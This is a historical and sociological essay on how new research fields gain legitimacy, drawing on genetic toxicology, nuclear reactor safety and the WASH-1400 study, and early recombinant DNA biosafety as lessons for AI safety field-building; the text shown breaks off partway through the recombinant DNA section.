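# How new research fields gain legitimacy and resources: lessons from emerging technologies for AI safety

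## What makes a research field legitimate

Sociologists and historians of science study how new research fields form, and why some gain jobs, money and influence over public policy while others stay small or disappear. This is a practical question for people engaged in field-building, which means deliberately enlarging or shaping a field, as distinct from doing its research. Field-building is common in AI safety, a young field whose researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems. They have historically emphasised severe risks from advanced systems, and people disagree about the field's boundaries. Some of these researchers have asked sociologists for advice. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, Muehlhauser (2014) asked the sociologist Scott Frickel who might use such research. Frickel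 suggested scientists who want to redirect their own disciplines, but said the theory was still being developed as a guide to doing so.

A research field is a group of researchers who share problems, methods and venues (journals, conferences, societies) and who recognise one another as working on the same thing. In the 1960s many geneticists used chemicals to cause mutations, but this shared technique did not make them a field. Frickel (2004) found in *Chemical Consequences* that their networks formed around the organism each laboratory kept, such as the fruit fly or the bacterium *E. coli*, and that they rarely compared results across laboratories.

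Legitimacy is the general perception that a field's work is proper and worth supporting, whether among scientists, funders, governments or the public. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three kinds. The scheme is about organisations, but it carries over to fields well enough:

- Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the audience. A drug company may support research on quick safety tests because it would rather learn early that a compound is harmful.
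- Moral legitimacy rests on approval of the work as right. People may back research on inherited genetic damage because they think they owe it to later generations, though they gain nothing themselves.
- Cognitive legitimacy exists when people understand an activity and take it for granted. Nobody asks a university why it has a physics department.

A research field needs resources: funding, posts, equipment, data, journal space and recruits. Legitimacy attracts these resources, which in turn fund the journals and professorships that make a field look legitimate, so it is hard to tell which came first. A field becomes self-sustaining when it can attract money and expertise without relying on one small group of people or funders.

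### Movements inside science

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) is the best-known general account of how fields become legitimate. It starts from the observation that scientists who want to change a discipline behave rather like people in a social movement. Frickel and Gross define a scientific/intellectual movement as an organised collective effort to change what a discipline studies or believes, against resistance from others in it. Resistance is part of the definition because researchers whose ideas meet no opposition don't need a movement. Movements end when they fail or when their programme becomes ordinary science.

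Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about when such movements emerge and succeed:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main intellectual tendencies of their day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, funding, prestige and organisations.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more places it has where members can spend time with potential recruits: laboratories, conferences, research retreats, university departments.
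4. Its success depends on framing, that is, on members presenting their ideas in ways that speak to the concerns of people already working in the field or fields they want to change.

The two sociologists drew these propositions from existing case studies, and Muehlhauser describes them as a starting point, well short of a comprehensive analysis. "Theory" may be too strong a word for them. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay on the article's approach to causation, objects that the article offers generalisations about which conditions help a movement but only sketches how those conditions produce their effects. The second proposition has a further problem. Success itself brings a movement resources, so the proposition has content only if an observer can find the resources before the success.

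### Genetic toxicology

Frickel had already studied one movement closely, and it shows how the propositions work in practice. The movement was genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other outside agents damage genes and how to test for the damage. In 1941, through wartime research on mustard gas, the geneticist Charlotte Auerbach and the pharmacologist John Michael Robson discovered that chemicals can cause mutations. For the next two decades geneticists treated such chemicals, called mutagens, as laboratory tools. Then a few of them began to worry that mutagens in pesticides, food additives and medicines might damage sperm and egg cells and so harm later generations.

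These were eminent people, but at first they made almost no progress. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on mutation, put the case to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1962 and drew little interest. Alexander Hollaender, who was well connected in Washington science, ran the Biology Division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal nuclear laboratory in Tennessee. Around 1964 he tried to start a programme on chemical mutagens there, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which funded the division to study radiation, disliked the idea. He then used a small Ford Foundation travel grant to visit universities and a hospital, and also approached chemical companies and two scientific societies, but nobody wanted the programme. In 1966 a panel of geneticists advising the National Institutes of Health discussed the problem, but the institutes' director twice declined to publish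 the resulting report. James Crow, the panel's chair, finally placed it in the magazine *Scientist and Citizen* in 1968.

By Frickel's account, the central facts about chemical mutagens were much the same in 1968 as in 1960. Scientists still could not show directly that chemicals that damaged the genes of bacteria or flies would also damage human genes. But funding and organisation did change. Federal support for basic research fell by 10 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1971. Oak Ridge, short of funds, looked for other sponsors, and by 1969 about 14 percent of its work was non-nuclear, most of it on the environment and health. Also in 1969, the government established the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which gave mutation research its own branch in 1972.

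Hollaender had by then stepped down as director, and Oak Ridge was paying the former director more or less to organise scientists. Early in 1969, Hollaender and a few colleagues founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. Its endowment was 110 shares of oil-company stock, which Hollaender got from friends at the Anderson Foundation. The society charged $10 a year, admitted people without genetics degrees, and grew from 87 members in June 1969 to 452 a year later. Drug and chemical companies gave about $6,000 for its second conference. Hollaender had wanted industry involved from the beginning, expecting that companies would then resist regulation less. The government provided larger and steadier funding. In 1972, the FDA and the new environmental health institute committed large sums to the society's information centre at Oak Ridge, whose staff collected and indexed published results on chemical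 mutagens. By 1977, the institute was paying $190,000 a year for the centre. No university department trained genetic toxicologists, so the society ran its own workshops to teach the tests.

The society's members reached regulators largely through people they already knew. Several belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, whose committees helped plan training sessions for staff from industry and the agencies. Three members testified at Senate hearings on chemicals in 1971. Afterwards, Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked three agencies whether current food safety standards were adequate and sent their answers to the society to assess. The FDA-run National Center for Toxicological Research asked Hollaender to nominate scientific advisers, and four members served on the committee that wrote its first report on mutation testing. Samuel Epstein, a founding member, had helped draft the original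 version of the Toxic Substances Control Act. When Congress passed the act in 1976, it included mutagenicity in the testing requirements for new chemicals, which created demand for genetic toxicologists' expertise.

All four propositions fit this history. High-status scientists complained, federal laboratories and agencies supplied money and posts, and workshops and conferences brought in recruits. The organisers framed the human gene pool as a fragile natural resource, borrowing the plot of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides, and this appealed to both geneticists and environmentalists. But Frickel finished his book on this history a year before the theory appeared, so the history is not an independent test of the theory.

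The timing is more informative, and it suggests that complaints from eminent scientists are not enough. DeMarini, writing from inside the field, traces the society's founding to "mounting concern from influential scientists", but influential scientists were already concerned in 1962. Other insiders also credit the steady growth of knowledge, better laboratory techniques and the environmental movement. Frickel, who interviewed 31 scientists and worked through the society's archives, thinks this account is seriously incomplete because it leaves out the organising. Frickel also doubts that Hollaender was indispensable to the founding, since someone less well placed could almost certainly have set up the society, though building a science from it was a different task. That seems right, but the budget squeeze, the new institute, the society and the surge in environmental concern all arrived within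 about two years of one another, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects.

The founders of genetic toxicology did not get everything they wanted. They started the field because they worried about damage to future generations, but this has not been a priority for most genetic toxicologists or their funders. Regulators and drug companies came to value the field's mutation tests mainly as a cheap way to screen for substances that cause cancer.

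### Boundaries, jurisdictions and sudden events

The Environmental Mutagen Society presented itself strictly as a learned society. When the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked for information, Hollaender proposed that the society provide facts but stay out of any campaign. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, calls this boundary work, the effort scientists make to define some people or claims as inside science and others as outside it. Gieryn observes that these distinctions have practical effects even though philosophers may never agree on what separates science from everything else. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and the people counted as scientists get the salaries. Scientists also draw the boundary differently depending on their rival. The Victorian physicist John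 Tyndall, who wanted public money for science, stressed experiment and practical use when the competitor was the Church, and pure theoretical understanding when it was engineers. Boundary work helped the mutagen researchers because companies could not easily dismiss them as activists. Their Japanese counterparts reported in 1972 that left-wing parties had used the issue to attack the government, and that this had been a major problem for their society.

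A group needs jurisdiction as well as scientific standing to become the one officials consult. Jurisdiction is a profession's accepted claim to be the authority on a set of problems, an idea the sociologist Andrew Abbott developed in *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott argues that professions compete for the same problems, so the history of one makes little sense without its neighbours'. For instance, neurologists and then psychiatrists took over troubles that people had once brought to the clergy. A profession has to establish its claim in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and may succeed in one but fail in another. Newcomers can also gain jurisdiction, as bioethicists did when they took up questions that doctors had been used to settling among themselves. The mutagen society's council recognised this competition. When some members proposed in 1970 to widen the society's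 scope to cancer and birth defects, the council kept postponing the decision because inherited mutation was the one subject on which no rival health science could claim expertise.

A third body of work deals with luck and readiness. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods develop more or less separately, and that policy changes when they briefly come together. Specialists who have a proposal ready can then attach it to the current problem, while those who start drafting after the news breaks are usually too late. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied disasters including earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on government agendas depended a good deal on whether an organised community of experts or advocates was ready to use them.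 For research fields, a catalytic event can be defined more broadly as an accident, attack, discovery or product launch that suddenly raises demand for a field's expertise. Genetic toxicology had no obvious catalytic event, so its organisers had to use disasters from outside the field to make an invisible danger vivid.

### Four mechanisms, and what would count as evidence

People often give four explanations for a field's rise: elite endorsement, catalytic events, philanthropic funding and professionalisation. These are easy to assert after the fact, so it helps to decide beforehand what evidence would count against each.

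Elite endorsement is public support for a field from people or bodies that already have high standing. The case that it helped a field is stronger if the support came before the money and recruits, and if it led to a specific opportunity, such as an agency head citing a famous scientist's letter when setting up a programme. The case is weaker if the famous supporters signed on once the field was already growing, or if they spoke up and nothing followed, as happened to Muller at the FDA.

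If a catalytic event speeds up a field's growth, then funding, hiring or rule-making should jump soon after it. Ideally, the new rules should also contain proposals that specialists had written before the event. If the field was already growing just as fast, the event probably gets too much credit. Comparable accidents that changed nothing are also evidence against this mechanism, as are fields that rose without an accident.

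The case for philanthropic funding, meaning money from private foundations and donors, is strong where donors paid for work that nobody else would fund and their grantees went on to win university or government support. It is weak where many others were already funding the work, because the donors' money may then have made little or no difference. A field that collapses when its main donor leaves is mixed evidence, since the money clearly mattered but did not make the field self-sustaining.

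Professionalisation is the growth of training, credentials, standards, societies and jobs that mark who is qualified to do the work. It can be a cause or a result of a field's legitimacy, and the two are especially easy to confuse. It may have earned a group authority if officials began to defer to the group after it had set standards and trained people, but credentials that appeared only after a law created demand for them are a result. Genetic toxicology has some of each, since its workshops began in 1970 and private testing laboratories multiplied after the 1976 act. A field that has journals and societies but is still ignored by outsiders would be evidence against the idea that professionalisation brings legitimacy.

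### The problem of studying only successes

Histories of successful fields cannot show on their own what helped those fields succeed. Suppose a historian studies ten successful fields and finds that nine had eminent backers. If forty other fields failed over the same period and 36 of them also had eminent backers, then 9 of the 45 fields with backers succeeded, as did 1 of the 5 without. Both rates are 20 percent, so the backers made no visible difference. If only 4 of the forty failed fields had eminent backers, the success rates would be 69 percent with them and about 3 percent without. The ten histories would be identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires evidence about the fields that failed.

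Failures are hard to study because a field that never formed leaves no society, archive or retired founders to interview. Frickel, citing the historian Lynn Nyhart, notes that even moderately successful fields get too little attention. Frickel and Gross included failed movements among their illustrations but did not sample them systematically. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel said that case studies alone reveal relatively little about the wider conditions that produce movements. He called for explicitly comparative research, but admitted that he did not yet have a good way to identify and code movements across disciplines and decades. One later attempt at comparison scores ten technology fields on a common list of factors.

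Even in a sample that included failed fields, support from eminent scientists and foundations could correlate with success without causing it, because they may be good at choosing ideas that would have prospered anyway. Comparing different periods in a single field's history sometimes helps. Between 1962 and 1968, genetic toxicology had most of the people and nearly all of the facts that it had in 1969, but it was not yet a field.

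## Nuclear reactor safety

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sponsored specialists in reactor safety from the beginning, whereas genetic toxicologists spent years looking for a sponsor. But the AEC was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, and it wanted the specialists to show that a disastrous accident was extremely unlikely. They spent about twenty-five years trying to estimate the probability of one. Their eventual method, probabilistic risk assessment, lists the ways a plant could fail and estimates how likely and how harmful each would be.

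### A safe distance and a frightening report

In 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee of independent technical experts, led by the physicist Edward Teller. The committee first relied on distance, with a rule that nobody should live within 0.01 × √P miles of a reactor, where P is the reactor's power in kilowatts (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400*, a history published by the AEC's successor agency). A 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, therefore needed five uninhabited miles on every side. Even Hanford's huge site was too small for that, and the government needed the plutonium for weapons.

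The committee then asked General Electric, which ran Hanford, for foolproof safety devices, but the company never found any. Probability seemed to offer an alternative. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) recounts that in 1950 the committee said it would be reassured if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. Three years later, General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, then estimating the probability of each and combining them. The company gave up after eight months because its staff could not think of every path to failure. Bartel adds that the statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's subjects.

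So the AEC continued to rely on engineering judgement. Designers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, and showed that the plant's safety equipment could cope with each. They added generous safety margins and several independent barriers, but did not calculate the odds of a worse accident.

In 1957, while Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, a law on liability for nuclear accidents, it asked what the worst accident might do. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat that lost its cooling water, emergency cooling and containment (the sealed building around the reactor) all at once. They calculated that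 the accident could kill up to 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

The probability came from a poll of experts, some of whom refused to give a number. On this basis the AEC suggested odds of around one in a million for each year a reactor runs, but it admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Opponents of nuclear power could now quote an official death toll, and the AEC could respond only with a guess at the probability.

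### The search for a credible number

In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, asked for an update of the worst-case accident estimate. Its members expected newer safety systems to lower the estimate, but the AEC's head of reactor research had warned them that applying the same methods to larger reactors might raise it. The update raised it to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

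The AEC then tried again to estimate the probability of a major accident. The Planning Research Corporation, working from the little operating experience available, estimated that one would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. The record was too short to support a much lower limit, because a few hundred years without an accident would be unsurprising even if accidents happened once in 500. At that limit, a future fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents every year. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data and diagrams of the safety systems, put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year, or between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff decided these estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

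Few people outside the agency were pressing it for an answer. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, cites a 1956 poll in which 69 percent of respondents had no fear of a nuclear plant in their community. Then, in 1963, General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to stimulate the market. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and by the late 1960s utilities were rushing to order reactors.

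These reactors were also so much larger that the AEC could no longer count on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened inside. In 1966, while reviewing plans for plants in Illinois and New York, experts realised that a core this big might melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the molten core would carry on to China.

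Some safety advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted stronger containments and more varied safety systems. General Electric wanted to prevent meltdowns by adding more backups to the emergency cooling system, and asked the AEC to judge designs by the probability of accidents. It also argued, correctly it turned out, that the official list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The AEC refused to relax containment requirements in exchange for better cooling. But a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed that emergency cooling could be made reliable enough to rule out a meltdown, and the AEC shifted its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of cooling systems. An industry association said that further research on extreme accidents was unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to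 occur".

Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, saw that the AEC could no longer say the worst accident would harm nobody. It could only say that such an accident was too improbable to worry about, so the lack of an estimate of that probability mattered much more.

### Fault trees and the quarrel over a failed shutdown

By then engineers had a better tool, the fault tree, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the American missile programme. An analyst starts with the failure to be avoided and works backwards through its possible causes. If several things must go wrong together to cause the failure, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If any one of several things is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is approximately correct when they are small.

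Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and needs only one. Each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1/100 × 1/100 of the time, or once in 10,000. But perhaps the same mechanic services both pumps, and once in 1,000 times has adjusted both wrongly. The probability of losing both pumps is then 1/10,000 + 1/1,000, or about 11 in 10,000. The shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure, makes total failure eleven times as likely as the first calculation suggested. Adding a third pump hardly helps. The chance of three independent failures is only one in a million, but the mechanic can still disable all three, so the total only falls to about 10 in 10,000.

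The same problem led to an argument about emergency shutdowns, or scrams, in which operators or automatic systems stop a reactor by inserting its control rods. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, pointed out that routine upsets requiring a scram happened about once a year at each plant. Epler estimated that scrams failed about once in 1,000 attempts, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average about one failure a year. General Electric put the probability at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion, which is roughly 400 billion times lower than Epler's estimate.

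Epler had allowed for common causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect in identical parts. General Electric's figure could be right only if the combined probability of all such causes was below one in 400 trillion. Yet a single defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Stephen Hanauer, a senior technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's estimate "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds of failure between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

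The dispute led the AEC's staff to write down an informal target for the first time. The chance of a major accident was to be no more than one in a million per reactor-year, and the chance of any single type no more than one in ten million. Nobody could check whether a plant met the target, because even 1,000 reactors would need 10,000 years to accumulate ten million reactor-years. Hanauer also doubted that analysts could be sure they had thought of every kind of failure. NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s and was already moving away from them because the results were so uncertain.

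Setting a target also required deciding how much risk was acceptable. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a curve that set a maximum probability for each size of radioactive release. Larger releases had to be rarer, and Farmer made the limit for the largest stricter still because he believed people minded one big accident more than many small ones. Two years later Chauncey Starr, a dean of engineering in Los Angeles, proposed judging all technologies on a common scale of risks and benefits. He asked "How safe is safe enough?" and calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost anything else. Wellock credits Starr with helping to inspire the wider field of risk analysis, whose researchers later found that the public's distrust of experts made his question much harder than he had imagined.

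### Why the AEC commissioned WASH-1400

By the end of the 1960s, reactor safety specialists were working on the same problems and shared much of their method. The AEC still had doubts about estimating the overall risk, but political trouble changed its mind.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked the AEC for the unpublished update. It refused but promised an entirely new study. That year the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became a rival to the AEC, and a law now required the AEC to describe the environmental effects of each plant it licensed. The AEC left the worst accidents out of these statements because it judged their odds to be one in 100 million, and the EPA pressed it to justify that figure with more than judgement. In 1971 a federal court found that the AEC had not considered a wide enough range of hazards. Public hearings on emergency cooling began in January 1972,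 and opponents accused the AEC of silencing a staff member who disagreed with it. Even the AEC's allies on the Joint Committee were talking of breaking it up.

The promised study had meanwhile made no progress. The AEC had planned to give it a few employees and about $200,000, but those employees were busy with licence applications. Saul Levine, an AEC official on loan to the Joint Committee, suggested that the committee demand a study of accident probabilities and consequences, and in late 1971 the committee's staff pressed the AEC to begin. The AEC wanted an outsider to lead the work, and in March 1972 it approached Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hanauer wondered whether the agency dared attempt the study before it knew how to do it. Levine became the study's full-time manager, and it eventually employed nearly 60 experts and cost about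 $3 million.

The AEC's leaders mostly hoped that Rasmussen would bury WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, feared the opposite result so much that he resisted any estimate of consequences until Rasmussen had shown that the probabilities were low. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. In May 1973, when Rasmussen had done very little of the fault-tree work, he offered a preliminary estimate of one in a million for the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects, and Ramey agreed to the full study.

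### Publication and partial rejection

Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree runs forward from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Fault trees supply the probability of each branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that accident.

The draft of WASH-1400, released in August 1974, put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times the figure that had persuaded Ramey. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Large pipe breaks, on which designers had spent most of their effort, contributed much less. The team also found that most accidents would do less harm than people had feared. But the worst case was still 3,300 prompt deaths, almost the same as in WASH-740, according to *Rasmussen and the CANDU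 Reactor*, a summary by the Canadian campaign group CCNR. The new study was reassuring because it gave that outcome a very low probability.

Congress abolished the AEC before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, because people had come to see promoting and regulating nuclear power as incompatible duties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975. It published the report that October and stated in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. An executive summary made similar comparisons with air crashes and other familiar dangers. These comparisons put Rasmussen's highly uncertain estimates beside risks that statisticians could measure from long records.

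Critics attacked the study at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged it at book length in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), and Representative Morris Udall, whose committee held hearings on the study, complained that its presentation misled people about how certain the conclusions were. The NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more, but they found poor data, mistaken statistics and inadequate treatment of common-cause failures in the study. They concluded that the team had understated its uncertainty, though they could not say by how much, or whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. One member, the Princeton physicist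 Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established.

In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues also criticised the NRC for neglecting the study's most useful results. They wrote that the agency's research and regulatory staff were paying too little attention to small leaks and human error.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable. But the policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress supported wider use of risk assessment where the data were good enough (Hendrie, 1979), and the NRC ordered its staff to prepare detailed procedures by the end of June. Newspapers reported only the rejection. A senior official later recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

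### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and failed to close, but an indicator in the control room led the operators to believe that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for hours. The operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation reached the public. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened in cinemas twelve days earlier.

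The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error. Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the NRC's website, that probabilistic risk assessment had been dead for two months when the accident rescued it. Official inquiries called for more use of the method. The NRC began studies of earthquakes, fires and human reliability, all weak points in WASH-1400, and by 1982 its chairman was calling risk assessment important for licensing, new rules and research priorities. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using the method in all regulatory matters as far as methods and data allowed.

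However, the accident supported only WASH-1400's ranking of risks, which put small leaks and human error near the top. Lewis and colleagues had praised this part of the study and complained that the NRC was ignoring it. But Rasmussen's team had analysed a pressurised-water reactor from a different manufacturer, and Bartel notes that they had not identified a sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed. The accident also did not confirm the overall probability. With 72 reactors operating in the United States, odds of one in 17,000 per reactor per year imply a meltdown about every 236 years, and the country had one less than four years after the report. This could have been bad luck, since one event is weak evidence about a rate.

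Most histories of this episode also come from writers with ties to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Wellock is the NRC's historian, Walker held that job before him, and Bartel wrote for the agency. Wellock and Walker both state that their views are their own. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an outside critic, later objected that the NRC required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the results were too optimistic.

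### The Kemeny Commission

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the fundamental problems were with people and organisations. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on the largest pipe breaks, which automatic equipment must handle within moments, and had neglected slower accidents, in which operators have time to help or to make things worse. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The commissioners also called for prompt research into severe core damage, which the AEC had shifted its research away from in the late 1960s.

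Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, already had knowledge that could have prevented the accident. Thirteen months earlier, one of its engineers had described a similar incident in which operators wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it did not send any.

The commissioners also severely criticized the NRC. Four years after Congress separated regulation from promotion, they found that the AEC's promotional attitudes still influenced some senior officials, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. They recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator from outside, which did not happen. Their findings suggest that creating a new agency does little to change attitudes if most of its staff come from the old one.

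### The industry inspects itself

The Kemeny Commission also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards. In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every American nuclear power plant but has no legal authority. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's investigative office, describes how the system worked by then. INPO evaluated each plant roughly every 17 months against objectives more demanding than the legal minimum, and left the utility to decide how to meet them. It also analysed incidents and circulated warnings to other plants, as nobody had done with the Babcock & Wilcox engineer's memo.

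INPO's main sanction is embarrassment in front of peers. Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one large utility said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear units but knew less about two of his coal-fired ones.

Utilities have several reasons to put up with INPO's evaluations. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the Price-Anderson Act also in effect made the utilities insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO sends its evaluations to an insurer that the utilities own. INPO's work may also save utilities money directly. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the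 nuclear safety policeman*, quotes an INPO executive's estimate that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and cites a 1998 MIT analysis that credited INPO's work with reducing unexpected shutdowns.

INPO's reports are secret. INPO told GAO that publishing them would make plant staff less candid and utilities defensive, so that utilities would aim only for bare compliance. In 1984 the NRC refused to give copies of INPO reports to a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, which sued. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) records that a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in 1992, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company has provided voluntarily and would not normally publish.

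Critics such as Nukewatch, an antinuclear group, object that INPO does work like a regulator's without leaving the public record that a regulator must. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, INPO warned every utility, but not the public, about relief valves with wrong settings at three plants. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections in 1991, but in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

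INPO's argument about candour is plausible, since people do hide mistakes that might appear in a newspaper. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how strict the evaluations are, so they must rely on the word of people close to the system. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair in 2026, told Camacho that INPO is far more intrusive than the NRC. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that Nieh had earlier worked at INPO on loan from a utility. The NRC now plans fewer inspections of its own, which Nieh justifies by the strength of the industry's safety culture. But by April 2026, only one of the nine companies in the government's pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

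### Did the accident make the field?

Three Mile Island is an obvious candidate for a catalytic event, and the case is strong for INPO. The utilities created INPO within months of the accident, for a purpose that had not previously led them to form such an organization.

The case is weaker for probabilistic risk assessment. Fault trees were 17 years old in 1979, dozens of people had worked on WASH-1400, and Levine had become the NRC's director of research. The January statement had already endorsed wider use of the method, so it would probably have spread without the accident, though perhaps slowly, because the staff were so discouraged. Earlier warnings had achieved less. The incident that alarmed the Babcock & Wilcox engineer led to no new instructions. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. The NRC changed its approach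 to fire protection afterward, but it still disowned WASH-1400's risk estimate four years later.

Even after Three Mile Island, the NRC was slow to act on some of the specialists' concerns. WASH-1400 had identified the complete loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The argument over failed shutdowns, which began in 1969, took about 15 years to settle. Neither problem had played a part in the accident, which seems to have helped the specialists most where it resembled what they had warned about.

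Much of the field's growth therefore came earlier, from the AEC's need to defend nuclear power. The AEC funded WASH-1400 for that reason, but the funding depended on officials expecting a favorable answer. Ramey dropped his opposition when he heard odds of one in a million. If Rasmussen had known in May 1973 that the figure would be closer to one in 17,000, the AEC might not have let the study go ahead.

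## Recombinant DNA research and biosafety

The Atomic Energy Commission funded reactor safety research because it had a technology to defend. In recombinant DNA research, the molecular biologists doing the experiments raised the alarm themselves, before anyone had been harmed, and within two years the US government had safety rules based on their advice. The Rockefeller Foundation had helped to build their field.

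Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, usually from different species. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the usual procedure. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. A researcher extracts some plasmids and cuts them open with an enzyme, then uses a similar enzyme to cut up DNA from another cell, such as a frog's. When the researcher mixes the two, some of the loops close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The added DNA usually amounts to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own, but if the bacterium can read an added gene, it may make a protein that no bacterium made before, such as human insulin.

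### The 1974 letter

The usual host for these experiments was *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of European biologists' part in the debate, recounts that Berg lectured on the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and that about eighty people then argued about the hazards until midnight. Berg decided not to put the virus's genes into bacteria.

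By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California had made DNA splicing much easier, and other scientists were writing to ask for their plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the type of experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg said. That June, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy gave the job to a committee led by Berg and made up largely of scientists who did this research themselves.

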